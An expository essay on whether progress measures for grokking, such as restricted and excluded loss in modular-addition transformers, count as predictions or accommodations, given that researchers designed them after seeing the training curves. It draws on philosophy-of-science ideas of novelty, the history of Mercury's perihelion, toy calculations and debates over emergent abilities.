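# Prediction versus accommodation when progress measures are designed after seeing training curves

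## Background: grokking, progress measures and what counts as a prediction

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's internals at many points during training to follow a mechanism as it forms. Researchers became interested in these measures because of a puzzling pattern in some training runs, where performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps. A good progress measure would change gradually during the flat stretch, showing that something was building up. But researchers usually design the measure after training, when they have already seen the jump and have often worked out what the finished network does. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about the general problem, in which a hypothesis agrees with evidence that its author already had. They call it prediction versus accommodation.

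### Loss, checkpoints and grokking

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. At each step of training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers, computes the loss (a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. These examples form the training set. Researchers hold back other examples as a test set. Training loss is the loss on the training set, test loss is the loss on the test set, and accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A network with low training loss and high test loss has fitted its training examples without finding a rule that carries over to new ones. A training curve is a plot of loss or accuracy against training time.

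Researchers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint preserves the whole network at that moment, not just its loss. Almost all research on progress measures depends on this, because someone can reload the weights from step 5,000 a year later and compute a quantity that nobody had thought of during the run.

The most closely studied jump is grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported and named it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables of mathematical operations. The simplest operation is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 50 + 60 makes 13, because the count returns to zero at 97. The network trains on some of the table's 97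 × 97 = 9,409 entries and has to supply the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

Their most striking run used division on the same clock, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Power and colleagues chose this run's settings to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, and they trained for ten times their usual number of steps, so the thousandfold delay is an extreme case.

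The delay also varies. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set covered about 25 to 30 per cent of the table, taking away one more per cent raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, the training and test curves ran close together, so there was little delay. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y on the 97-hour clock, the network fit its training data but never generalised within the budget, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

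Grokking can also occur outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They used this explanation to induce grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and to remove it from the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared.

The standard example for progress measures is a later version of the addition task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and trained for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here each pass was a single training step. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent,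 but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Five runs from different random starting points all showed this pattern.

Grokking in these networks depended on regularisation, which is any pressure towards simpler solutions. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls all the weights a little towards zero at every step, and the networks did not grok without it or a substitute. This condition is not universal, since the million-step run of Power and colleagues had no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It converts each number into an angle on a circle, combines the two angles by rotation, and reads the answer off the result. Recovering the procedure inside a trained network from its weights and internal activity is called mechanistic interpretability.

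### What a progress measure is

A long flat stretch in a test curve may mean that training makes no useful progress until it finds a solution by chance, or that a solution is developing gradually but doesn't yet affect the curve. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tried to determine which explanation was right, using a task where the flat stretch is easy to understand.

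In the sparse parity task, the input *x* is a string of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the label χ_S(*x*) is the product of the values at a hidden set *S* of *k* positions. If a learner guesses that the set is *S′*, the average of χ_S(*x*)·χ_S′(*x*) over random inputs is 1 when *S′* = *S* and 0 otherwise. A guess with all but one position right is therefore no better correlated with the label than a guess with none right, so a learner could be close to finding *S* while its accuracy curve is still flat.

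If training were a random search, its success times would follow a geometric distribution, in which the single most likely time to succeed is the first attempt, so some runs should succeed very early. Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million trials. As an alternative explanation, they proved that for certain networks the average gradient (the direction in which training pushes each weight) already differs at the outset between the relevant and irrelevant positions. Each step then amplifies the relevant weights a little, and the loss drops only at the end of this process. Based on this theory, they tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, max|*w*_t − *w*_0|. This number grew during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on pure noise.

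Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as a single number, computed from the state of the training algorithm, that is predictive of the time to successful convergence. Nanda and colleagues credit them with the idea but word it differently, and later work has mostly followed the new wording. On their definition a progress measure has to meet three conditions:

- it changes before the sudden change in behaviour;
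- it is causally linked to that change;
- it varies more smoothly than the behaviour does.

Anyone can check the first and third conditions by comparing two curves. Checking the causal link requires more evidence, typically from an experiment that interferes with the mechanism to see whether the jump still happens at the expected point in training.

Under the first wording, a measure must give information about when the network will succeed, whereas the second requires only that the measure move before the jump, which someone can establish after the fact. Nanda and colleagues state that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

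The two teams also derived their measures differently. Barak and colleagues reasoned from a theory of what training should amplify. Nanda and colleagues first found that the finished network uses only a few frequencies on the circle, then defined two measures based on that mechanism. Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output that the mechanism uses. Excluded loss removes those parts and scores what is left on the training data. The team then computed both measures at earlier checkpoints.

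The second route is now the usual one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that researchers typically derive a progress measure by analysing the completed mechanism, then apply it to earlier checkpoints. The survey also covers cases outside grokking. In language models that learn by filling in missing words, for example, attention patterns that follow the grammar of a sentence appear before scores on a grammar test improve, and suppressing those patterns delays the improvement, which is evidence for the causal condition as well as for the order of events. Even so, Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of changes in behaviour is retrospective, and they ask for tests made in advance before anyone relies on such signals. They add that no one has shown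 that the quantitative findings on grokking transfer directly to large-scale language model training.

### Prediction, accommodation and two kinds of novelty

The word "prediction" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) point out in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a prediction, even on an input identical to one from its training, while philosophers reserve the word for agreement with evidence that the theory was not built to fit. The discussion below uses the philosophers' sense and applies it to researchers' hypotheses about networks.

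A hypothesis accommodates evidence, rather than predicts it, when its author built it to fit that evidence. The distinction matters most to those who accept predictivism, the much-disputed view that evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly when predicted than when accommodated. But even people who agree about predictivism can disagree about which cases count as predictions, because evidence can be new in more than one way.

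By the older criterion, temporal novelty, evidence is novel for a hypothesis if nobody knew it when the hypothesis was proposed. Popper and Lakatos both used versions of this criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes the obvious objection that it makes the support for a theory depend on when people happened to learn certain facts. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed judging novelty by how the theory was constructed instead, and Michael Gardner later named one form of this idea use-novelty. Evidence has use-novelty for a hypothesis if the author did not use it in building the hypothesis, whether or not the author knew it.

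Zahar's own example was the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 arcseconds of this motion per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the observed motion was larger, and by the time of general relativity they put the excess at 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) recounts how Einstein showed on November 18, 1915, that his new theory of gravity yields an additional 43. The evidence had no temporal novelty, but on Zahar's account it was use-novel because Einstein had not used Mercury's behaviour to construct the theory.

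The example simplifies the history. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso made the same calculation with a draft of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds. Einstein did not publish the figure and kept working on the draft for two more years. According to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022), he dropped its equations in 1915 and moved to general covariance, the requirement that the laws of physics take the same form in every coordinate system. The new equations gave 43 arcseconds and had no free constant that he could have tuned to Mercury. Yet in a letter ten days after the announcement, he listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons for giving up the draft. Janssen and Renn observe that the shortfall had evidently not worried him much in 1913, so it is hard to say how much it influenced him in 1915.

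So Mercury's orbit was not used to set any number in the final theory, but it may have been one reason for abandoning the theory's predecessor. Whether that counts as "use" depends on how strictly the word is defined, and the same ambiguity arises for progress measures. A researcher can use a training curve to tune a threshold until the measure moves at a convenient point, or can tune nothing but try several measures and keep the one that moves before the jump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related worry from Gardner, that a theorist who already knows a result may tailor a theory to it without noticing. He concluded that what the theorist knew may be the best criterion available, since it can be impossible to establish what the theorist used.

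For the modular-addition network, the training curve needs to be treated separately from the values of the measures at earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had the curve, with its jump at around epoch 10,000, and the finished network before they had the measures. The weights that determine the measures' earlier values also existed by then, but nobody could compute restricted loss at epoch 5,000 until somebody had defined it. Once computed, restricted loss turned out to begin falling after about epoch 1,400, some 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Since Nanda and colleagues had built the measure from the network that grokking produced, what does its early fall show about the mechanism behind the jump?

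## Reconstructing what was known and used when the measure was designed

How strongly the early fall in restricted loss supports the proposed mechanism depends on what Nanda and colleagues knew when they defined the measure, and on how much of that knowledge they used. The mechanism, the formula, its numbers and the division of training into phases each have a different history. A reader needs to understand the algorithm before following those histories.

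### The algorithm in the finished network

The network receives three symbols, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. Its single attention layer has four heads, which carry information from *a* and *b* to that position, and a layer of 512 neurons then processes the result. The network outputs 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer from 0 to 112, and the answer with the highest score is its answer. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

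They named the algorithm Fourier multiplication. It works with angles of the form wₖ = 2πk/113, where the whole number *k* is called a frequency. A number *a* corresponds to a rotation by wₖ*a*. Adding 113 to *a* adds exactly *k* full turns, so 7 and 120 end up at the same point on the circle, and the "modulo 113" part of the task takes care of itself. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, a lookup table that turns each symbol into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wₖ*a*), sin(wₖ*a*), cos(wₖ*b*) and sin(wₖ*b*). The table needs only 113 entries, so the network never has to learn the sine function in general.
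2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values together and combine the products into the sine and cosine of the summed angle:
   cos(wₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(wₖ*a*)cos(wₖ*b*) − sin(wₖ*a*)sin(wₖ*b*)
   sin(wₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(wₖ*a*)cos(wₖ*b*) + cos(wₖ*a*)sin(wₖ*b*)
3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights rotate back by wₖ*c*:
   cos(wₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(wₖ(*a* + *b*))cos(wₖ*c*) + sin(wₖ(*a* + *b*))sin(wₖ*c*)
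4. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

The last cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer and is smaller for every other *c*. One frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. For example, 50 + 70 = 120, so the right answer is 7. For the wrong answer 112, *a* + *b* − *c* is 8, and the cosine at frequency 14 is 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the cosine for the same wrong answer is −0.990. Adding the two cosines removes this near-tie, and adding a few more frequencies removes the others.

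Nanda and colleagues found all this in the final trained network. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because *k* and 113 − *k* give the same waves. The embedding had appreciable size at only six of them, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five, called the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sum of cosines at these five frequencies, with fitted weights, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

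They also tested the description by ablation, which means deleting part of a network's internal activity and measuring the damage. The sines and cosines of the five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the neurons' activity. Deleting those ten raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only those ten, the loss was half its original value.

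### From ablations to measures

Restricted and excluded loss are ablations of this kind, applied to earlier checkpoints. Write Z(*a*, *b*) for the list of 113 logits that a checkpoint produces for the pair (*a*, *b*). A Fourier transform rewrites Z, as a function of *a* and *b*, as a sum of waves. The part that belongs to the proposed mechanism is

K(*a*, *b*) = Σₖ [Aₖ cos(wₖ(*a* + *b*)) + Bₖ sin(wₖ(*a* + *b*))], for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52.

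Aₖ and Bₖ are lists of 113 coefficients, which have to be calculated afresh for each checkpoint. Aₖ, for example, is twice the average of Z(*a*, *b*)cos(wₖ(*a* + *b*)) over all 12,769 pairs. Write M for the average of Z over all pairs, and ℓ for the ordinary loss on one pair, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the logits give to the right answer. Then:

- restricted loss = the average of ℓ when M + K replaces Z;
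- excluded loss = the average of ℓ over the training pairs when Z − K replaces Z.

The reasoning behind excluded loss is that a network which has only memorised its training pairs should spread its activity over all the waves, so removing a few should do little harm. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda conceded that this is not entirely obvious, since memorisation might also use the key directions, but he thought it was probably fine in practice.

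The published descriptions leave some details unclear. The paper counts 20 terms for the five frequencies, one for each separate product such as cos(wₖ*a*)sin(wₖ*b*). In the interview, Nanda spoke of ten directions, which matches the formula above. Keeping all 20 products separately would also keep waves in *a* − *b*, which the algorithm does not use. He also described making the cut in the activity of the neurons, whereas the paper makes it in the logits. Anyone applying exactly the same measure to a new network would have to settle these points from the team's published code.

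### Three phases

With the two measures plotted against training time, Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases.

- **Memorisation, epochs 0 to 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together. Test loss and restricted loss stay high, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss are flat, but restricted loss begins to fall and excluded loss rises. The network's performance on its training data comes to depend more and more on the key frequencies. The sum of the squared weights falls too, which led the team to suggest that weight decay drives the change.
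- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss suddenly drops, restricted loss falls further and excluded loss levels off. The squared weights shrink sharply, and the weights become concentrated on fewer frequencies. On the team's reading, weight decay is removing what remains of the memorised solution, which had been spoiling the answers on test pairs.

Nanda and colleagues called it surprising that grokking happens during cleanup, after the network has learned the general mechanism. Their surprise is some evidence that they had not shaped the measures to give this result, although they reported being surprised only afterwards. Part of the finding also follows from how they separated the phases, since a sudden drop in test loss is one of the marks of cleanup. The 8,000 epochs of falling restricted loss before that drop do not follow from how the phases were separated. The measures also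 did not let the team predict when the drop would come.

### The order of discovery

Three accounts bear on how the work was done: the statement of who did what at the end of the paper; a long write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, that Nanda and Lieberum (2022) had earlier posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research; and the *AXRP* interview. The researchers gave all three after the fact, and none is a dated log.

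The work started from the training curve. Nanda said in the interview that he took up grokking because he had no idea what was happening in these runs and thought it should be possible to reverse-engineer such a small network. His co-author Tom Lieberum found a simplified, one-layer network that still grokked, and noticed that its weights and activity were strongly periodic. The accounts differ on the task. The paper's statement describes this early work as using modular addition, while the write-up credits Lieberum with replicating grokking on modular subtraction. If he first saw the periodicity in a subtraction network, the original clue to the mechanism came from a different run than the one the team went on to analyse.

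Nanda then studied the weights of the addition network. He said on AXRP that he took a week and a half to see the algorithm and another week or two to refine it. He insisted that the answer was not obvious beforehand, though he knew of a researcher at DeepMind who had independently found the same algorithm. He said he devised the measures only after that, then ran them on the checkpoints from training and saw the phases in the resulting plots. Other members of the team contributed later or in parallel. Lawrence Chan added a third measure, based on how unevenly the weights are spread over the frequencies, and examined how far the results held for other networks. Jacob Steinhardt suggested presenting the work in terms of progress measures.

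So the account runs from curve to weights to mechanism to measures to phases. The 2022 write-up complicates it in three places.

The first concerns which network the team treated as finished. Nanda and Lieberum disclose in a footnote that the run went on to 50,000 epochs. Nanda took the network from before a second, much smaller change near epoch 43,000, which he did not understand. After that change, the equals sign position attends significantly to itself. The paper's description of the mechanism treats that attention as negligible, which is accurate for the network it analyses, where it averages between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. The choice of which weights to explain therefore depended partly on having seen the curves. The Fourier algorithm may well have survived the later change, but Nanda wrote that he had not investigated the change properly.

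The formula for excluded loss also changed. The write-up removed one frequency at a time, while the paper removes all five together and puts the single-frequency plots in an appendix. The team had seen how the earlier version behaved on this run before revising it. The revision looks harmless, because removing the whole mechanism is the more natural test and both versions rise during the flat stretch, but the published formula is not the one Nanda first applied to the checkpoints.

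The phases changed most between the write-up and the paper, although both evidently describe the same run, since the key frequencies and final loss match. In the write-up, memorisation ends at about epoch 1,000, and interpolation between the memorised and general solutions follows until about epoch 9,000. The general solution develops rapidly between epochs 8,000 and 12,000, and the memorised one is removed between 9,000 and 13,000. In the paper, the circuit forms well before grokking, and only the cleanup is sudden. Both readings fit the restricted loss curve, which falls slowly for thousands of epochs and then steeply around the time of the jump. Nanda acknowledged on *AXRP* that this steep fall makes the distinction between circuit formation and cleanup "not perfectly pure".

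Several other things are simply unrecorded:

- whether anyone examined intermediate checkpoints before the measures existed;
- how many candidate measures Nanda tried. Replying to a comment on the write-up, he mentioned having "a lot of progress measures", all of which showed progress before grokking, but he did not list them or say whether he had dropped any;
- what cut-off separated a key frequency from a negligible one. For the other networks, the paper says only that the team took the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients";
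- what rule, if any, fixed the boundaries at 1,400 and 9,400 rather than at some nearby epoch.

### Known and used, item by item

The table shows what the accounts support. "Training curve" here means the plots of ordinary training and test loss, and "final weights" means the network's weights at epoch 40,000.

| Item | Did the team know the training curve? | Did they use it? | Did they know the final weights? | Did they use them? |
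|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism (Fourier multiplication) | Yes | Not for its content, as far as the accounts show. The curve guided the choice of problem and of the stopping point. | Yes | Yes, as the main source |
| Formula of the measures | Yes | Yes for excluded loss, which assumes an earlier memorised solution. Unclear for restricted loss. | Yes | Yes, through the mechanism and the ablations |
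| Key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42, 52) | Yes | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, read off directly |
| Phase boundaries | Yes | Yes, together with the curves of the measures | Yes | Indirectly, because the measures contain the key frequencies |

The team knew the training curve throughout, so it is not temporally novel for any of the four items, but its use-novelty varies from row to row.

The mechanism has the best claim to being independent of the training curve. Neither the trigonometric identities nor the evidence that the network uses them refers to when the network learned anything. Someone who had the final weights but had never heard of grokking could have found the same algorithm, so the mechanism was not made to fit the delay or the sudden jump. This claim is modest, because the curve did influence which network Nanda studied and where he stopped the run. What the curve could confirm is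 also limited. An algorithm for adding numbers implies nothing about training time without a hypothesis about how training builds it, and Nanda and colleagues got theirs, gradual formation followed by cleanup, from looking at the curves.

The formula for excluded loss depends on the training curve. It separates a memorised solution from a general one, and the team expected a memorised solution because the curve showed thousands of epochs of perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. They scored the measure on training data for the same reason. Restricted loss depends less on the curve, since it repeats an ablation that already made sense for the finished network. But Nanda wanted a quantity that would reveal progress during a plateau he had already seen, and nobody recorded which alternatives he considered. It is therefore safer not to treat the training curve as use-novel for either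 measure.

The key frequencies come from the end of the run, not from the training curve. They differ from one random starting point to another, apparently arbitrarily, so nobody could have listed them at epoch 5,000. Restricted loss at epoch 5,000 therefore uses information from epoch 40,000. That is legitimate in a study of how a known circuit formed, but it means the measure in this form can't be used to give warnings during training. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues mention avoiding this problem by calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. This version doesn't need the final weights, and they say its plots look broadly similar, though they don't show them. It still depends on knowing that the solution will consist of waves.

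There is no case for any kind of novelty in the phase boundaries, because the team drew them on the same plots that the boundaries describe, and moved them between 2022 and 2023.

The table leaves out the values of the measures at the intermediate checkpoints. If Nanda's recollection of the order is right, nobody knew these values when he wrote the first versions of the formulas. In that case, they were new in the stronger, temporal sense, both for the mechanism and for those first versions. Some were already known when excluded loss was revised, and the phases were defined from them. The early fall of restricted loss is therefore better evidence than the grokking curve it accompanies, though this depends on one researcher's memory of a few weeks' work.

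### A measure derived from theory

Barak and colleagues, by contrast, based their measure for the sparse parity task on a theory of how training finds the *k* hidden positions that determine the label. Each of the *n* inputs is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the inputs at those *k* positions.

The argument begins with a single neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. Barak and colleagues calculated the average gradient for each weight, using as the loss minus the product of the label and the output. For the weight on input xᵢ the result is minus the average of

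(label) × xᵢ × (1 if the inputs sum to zero or more, otherwise 0).

The label is a product of *k* inputs, and xᵢ² is always 1. Multiplying the label by xᵢ therefore cancels that input and leaves a product of *k* − 1 inputs if position *i* is one of the hidden ones, and gives a product of *k* + 1 inputs otherwise. The last factor in the expression is a majority vote, because it depends only on whether at least half of the inputs are +1. So each gradient measures how strongly a majority vote correlates with a product of inputs, and that product is two inputs shorter at the hidden positions. When *k* is small compared with *n*, a majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

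For example, with five inputs, two of them relevant, the average gradient is −3/16 for each relevant weight and +1/16 for each other weight. Gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, so its first step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the others by a third as much. The neuron cannot represent the right answer and its accuracy has not improved, but its weights already distinguish the relevant inputs from the others.

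Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. A function has a gap of size γ at the hidden set if the absolute value of its correlation with every product that leaves out one relevant input is at least γ larger than that of its correlation with any product that adds an irrelevant one. For the majority vote, γ shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −(*k* − 1)/2. Training uses only estimates of the average gradient from samples, and detecting a gap of size γ takes roughly 1/γ² samples, or about *n* to the power *k* − 1 here.

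From this they proved that a two-layer network will learn the task, given suitable starting weights and batches of examples so large that the relevant positions emerge in a single step. The measure follows from a rougher argument. If the average gradient stays close to its value at the start, each weight performs a random walk with a steady drift, which is larger for the relevant weights. After *t* steps, the drift has moved a weight by an amount proportional to *t*, and the random part has moved it by an amount proportional to only √*t*. The drift eventually dominates, and the largest change in any weight since the start, max|*w*_t − *w*_0|, becomes an estimate of it. Nothing in this formula comes from a trained network, and calculating it does not require knowing the hidden positions.

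The experiments went well beyond the conditions of the proof. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on tasks with up to 30 inputs and up to four relevant positions. Every kind solved every task in at least five of 25 trials for some learning rate, even when each step used a single example. Plots of individual weights showed the relevant ones growing during the plateau, and the loss improved visibly only once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones. For small *n*, the team calculated the gap exactly by averaging over every possible input. In a neuron with a sine-wave response, which the proof does not cover, the gap was consistently positive at the start of training and somewhat smaller than that of the majority vote. It then grew during training, which the theory does not explain.

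Another experiment varied the network's width (its number of neurons). The time to success stopped improving at large widths, as one would expect if training amplified a signal step by step. If training were a random search, adding neurons should have made success proportionally faster, because the search would run in parallel across them.

Even so, the theory came after plateaus had been seen. Barak and colleagues present it as an account of training curves they had observed, and the measure as one of several quantities they examined. They chose the measure using a heuristic sketch rather than a proof. As with Einstein and Mercury, the researchers knew the phenomenon but took no number from it. Restricted loss, the measure for modular addition, uses five frequencies from the end of the run it describes, whereas the parity measure uses only the weights at the start and at the current step.

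That independence also makes the measure weaker evidence for any particular mechanism. Barak and colleagues offer it as evidence against a random search with no memory and as a first attempt to quantify progress behind a flat curve. They say explicitly that they do not offer it as further evidence that training works through Fourier gaps. Many trivial quantities meet their definition of a progress measure, such as the number of steps taken so far by a program that tries every possible set of positions in a fixed order. A large movement in some weight likewise fits many accounts of learning, whereas restricted loss falls only if the output at particular frequencies starts to give the right answers.

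## Separating what the measure guaranteed from what could have failed

Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from a network that already gave the right answers, so part of the fall in restricted loss was certain before they computed it. A feature of the curve is evidence that the circuit formed gradually only if that feature could have been different, for instance if the circuit had formed all at once just before the jump. This requirement is close to what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity.

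### The two ends of each curve

Nanda and colleagues already knew where restricted loss would end. While checking their account of the finished network, they deleted everything from its logits except the waves at the key frequencies, and the loss dropped by 70 per cent to 0.00000007, which is the restricted loss at epoch 40,000. They also knew that the finished network does worse than guessing without its key frequencies, so excluded loss had to end high. In their four other runs with the same set-up, removing each finished network's own key frequencies likewise raised its loss, to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it.

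The start of each curve is just as predictable. An untrained network gives all 113 answers similar scores, so its loss is close to ln 113, or 4.73, and deleting some of the waves barely changes it. Neither measure can show a mechanism at that point because none has formed yet.

So restricted loss had to fall from about 4.73 to almost zero at some point during the run. It "improves during training" in any network that ends up relying on the chosen frequencies, however the network got there. Only the path between those two values could have been different, especially the lead, which is the number of training steps between the measure's change and the later change in behaviour.

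The third measure from the same study, the Gini coefficient, tracks how unevenly the weights are spread over the frequencies. Its starting and final values were also predictable, since training starts from random weights and ends with a network that uses only a few frequencies. But those values did not determine how the coefficient would change in between. It moved slowly for most of the run and rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping.

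The distance between the current weights and the final weights is at the opposite extreme, because nobody would take it as evidence of a mechanism. It is zero at the end by definition, and it tends to shrink before then even if the weights are wandering at random. In a random walk, the average squared distance to the endpoint is proportional to the number of steps left, so halfway through the walk the distance is typically about 71 per cent of what it was at the start. In a run that grokked, this distance would probably fall smoothly, starting long before the jump, but it would contain no information about Fourier waves or any other algorithm. Restricted loss is more specific, but it also depends on knowing where training ended, so we should treat its path with the same suspicion.

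### A toy network with 113 answers

A simplified network makes it possible to calculate where a lead comes from. Suppose that the mechanism gives the right answer a score *g* higher than each of the 112 wrong answers. The network has also memorised its training pairs, and on a test pair the leftover memory gives one wrong answer a bonus of 6. Restricted loss keeps only the mechanism's contribution, while ordinary test loss includes the bonus:

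- restricted loss = ln(1 + 112e^(−*g*))
- test loss = ln(1 + 111e^(−*g*) + e^(6−*g*))

| Margin *g* | Restricted loss | Test loss | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.73 | 6.24 | wrong |
| 2 | 2.78 | 4.26 | wrong |
| 4 | 1.12 | 2.34 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.82 | tie |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | right |

Accuracy jumps only when *g* passes 6, and by then restricted loss has already fallen by 95 per cent. If *g* grows by 0.001 per epoch, restricted loss halves by about epoch 2,450 and accuracy jumps at epoch 6,000, roughly 3,500 epochs later. If *g* instead stays at zero for most of the run and then grows a hundred times faster, the gap is about 35 epochs. The algorithm, the finished network, and the start and end of the curve are the same in both cases.

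A long lead therefore follows from two assumptions: the mechanism grows gradually, and noise from memorisation hides it for a while. The second is hardly in doubt for the modular-addition network, because it fitted its training pairs perfectly for thousands of epochs while failing on the rest. The first could have been false, and Nanda and colleagues also plotted two quantities that bear on it more directly. They fitted the logits at each checkpoint with cosines at the five key frequencies, and the coefficients, which correspond to *g*, grew gradually. When they kept only the key frequencies and measured accuracy instead of loss, accuracy rose before ordinary test accuracy did.

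The lead also depends on how large a change counts as the signal. With *g* growing at 0.001 per epoch, restricted loss has dropped by a tenth about 5,500 epochs before the jump and by half 3,500 epochs before, but it falls below 1 only 1,800 epochs before. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing the curve can choose among these leads. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports the same dependence for a different early signal of grokking. Lower thresholds give earlier alarms but also more false alarms on runs that never grok, so the paper gives each lead together with its false-alarm rate.

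Excluded loss tests a different claim. If memory supports the right answer on a training pair with a margin of 6, removing the mechanism leaves a loss of ln(1 + 112e^(−6)) = 0.24 whatever the value of *g*, so growth of the mechanism cannot raise it. The loss rises only if memory fades, to 1.12 at a margin of 4 and 2.78 at a margin of 2. The rise that Nanda and colleagues saw while training loss was flat is therefore evidence that the network was coming to rely less on memorisation, which restricted loss alone could not show.

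The toy network's test loss starts to fall as soon as *g* grows, whereas the real test loss stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs while restricted loss was falling. The toy network cannot reproduce that flat period with a fixed bonus. The bonus would have to grow along with the mechanism and then shrink during cleanup.

### Jumps produced by the choice of metric

Accuracy jumps when *g* reaches 6 because it doesn't reflect any improvement until the right answer has the top score. Nothing special happens to the toy mechanism at that point. A similar effect was central to a dispute about large language models, some of which succeed at tasks where smaller models score close to zero. Researchers had called these successes "emergent abilities" and described them as sharp and unpredictable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued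 that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers.

Their argument starts from a model's chance of getting a single digit right. Suppose this chance rises steadily with model size, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, the expected score goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59, which looks like a sudden jump. If the scorer counts wrong digits instead, the expected number falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

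Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models improved abruptly when scored on fully correct answers. When the team scored the same outputs by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement was smooth. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance on fully correct answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, the team found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. They also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing strict enough metrics.

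Later work repeats the warning but does not conclude that all jumps are of this kind. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two exam-style benchmarks with continuous metrics, including the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Improvement still began only once the model's general training loss had dropped below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous quantities break at the same time during training. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but others persist, for example as two separate clusters of results among models that differ only in their random starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning,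 recommends checking the metric first in any claim of emergence.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, worked out a case of grokking where the metric does account for the whole jump. A "student" that can only take weighted sums of its input features learns to copy a "teacher" of the same type. Its test loss is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, up to a constant factor. If there are more training examples than input features, the student's weights approach the teacher's and this distance shrinks smoothly to zero. An answer counts as correct when its squared error is below a fixed threshold.

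Late in training, the test loss in this model is approximately the training loss multiplied by 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. For λ = 0.9, the factor is about 380. Training loss therefore falls below the threshold long before test loss, and the accuracy curves look like grokking. Levi and colleagues stress that nothing interesting happens at the threshold.

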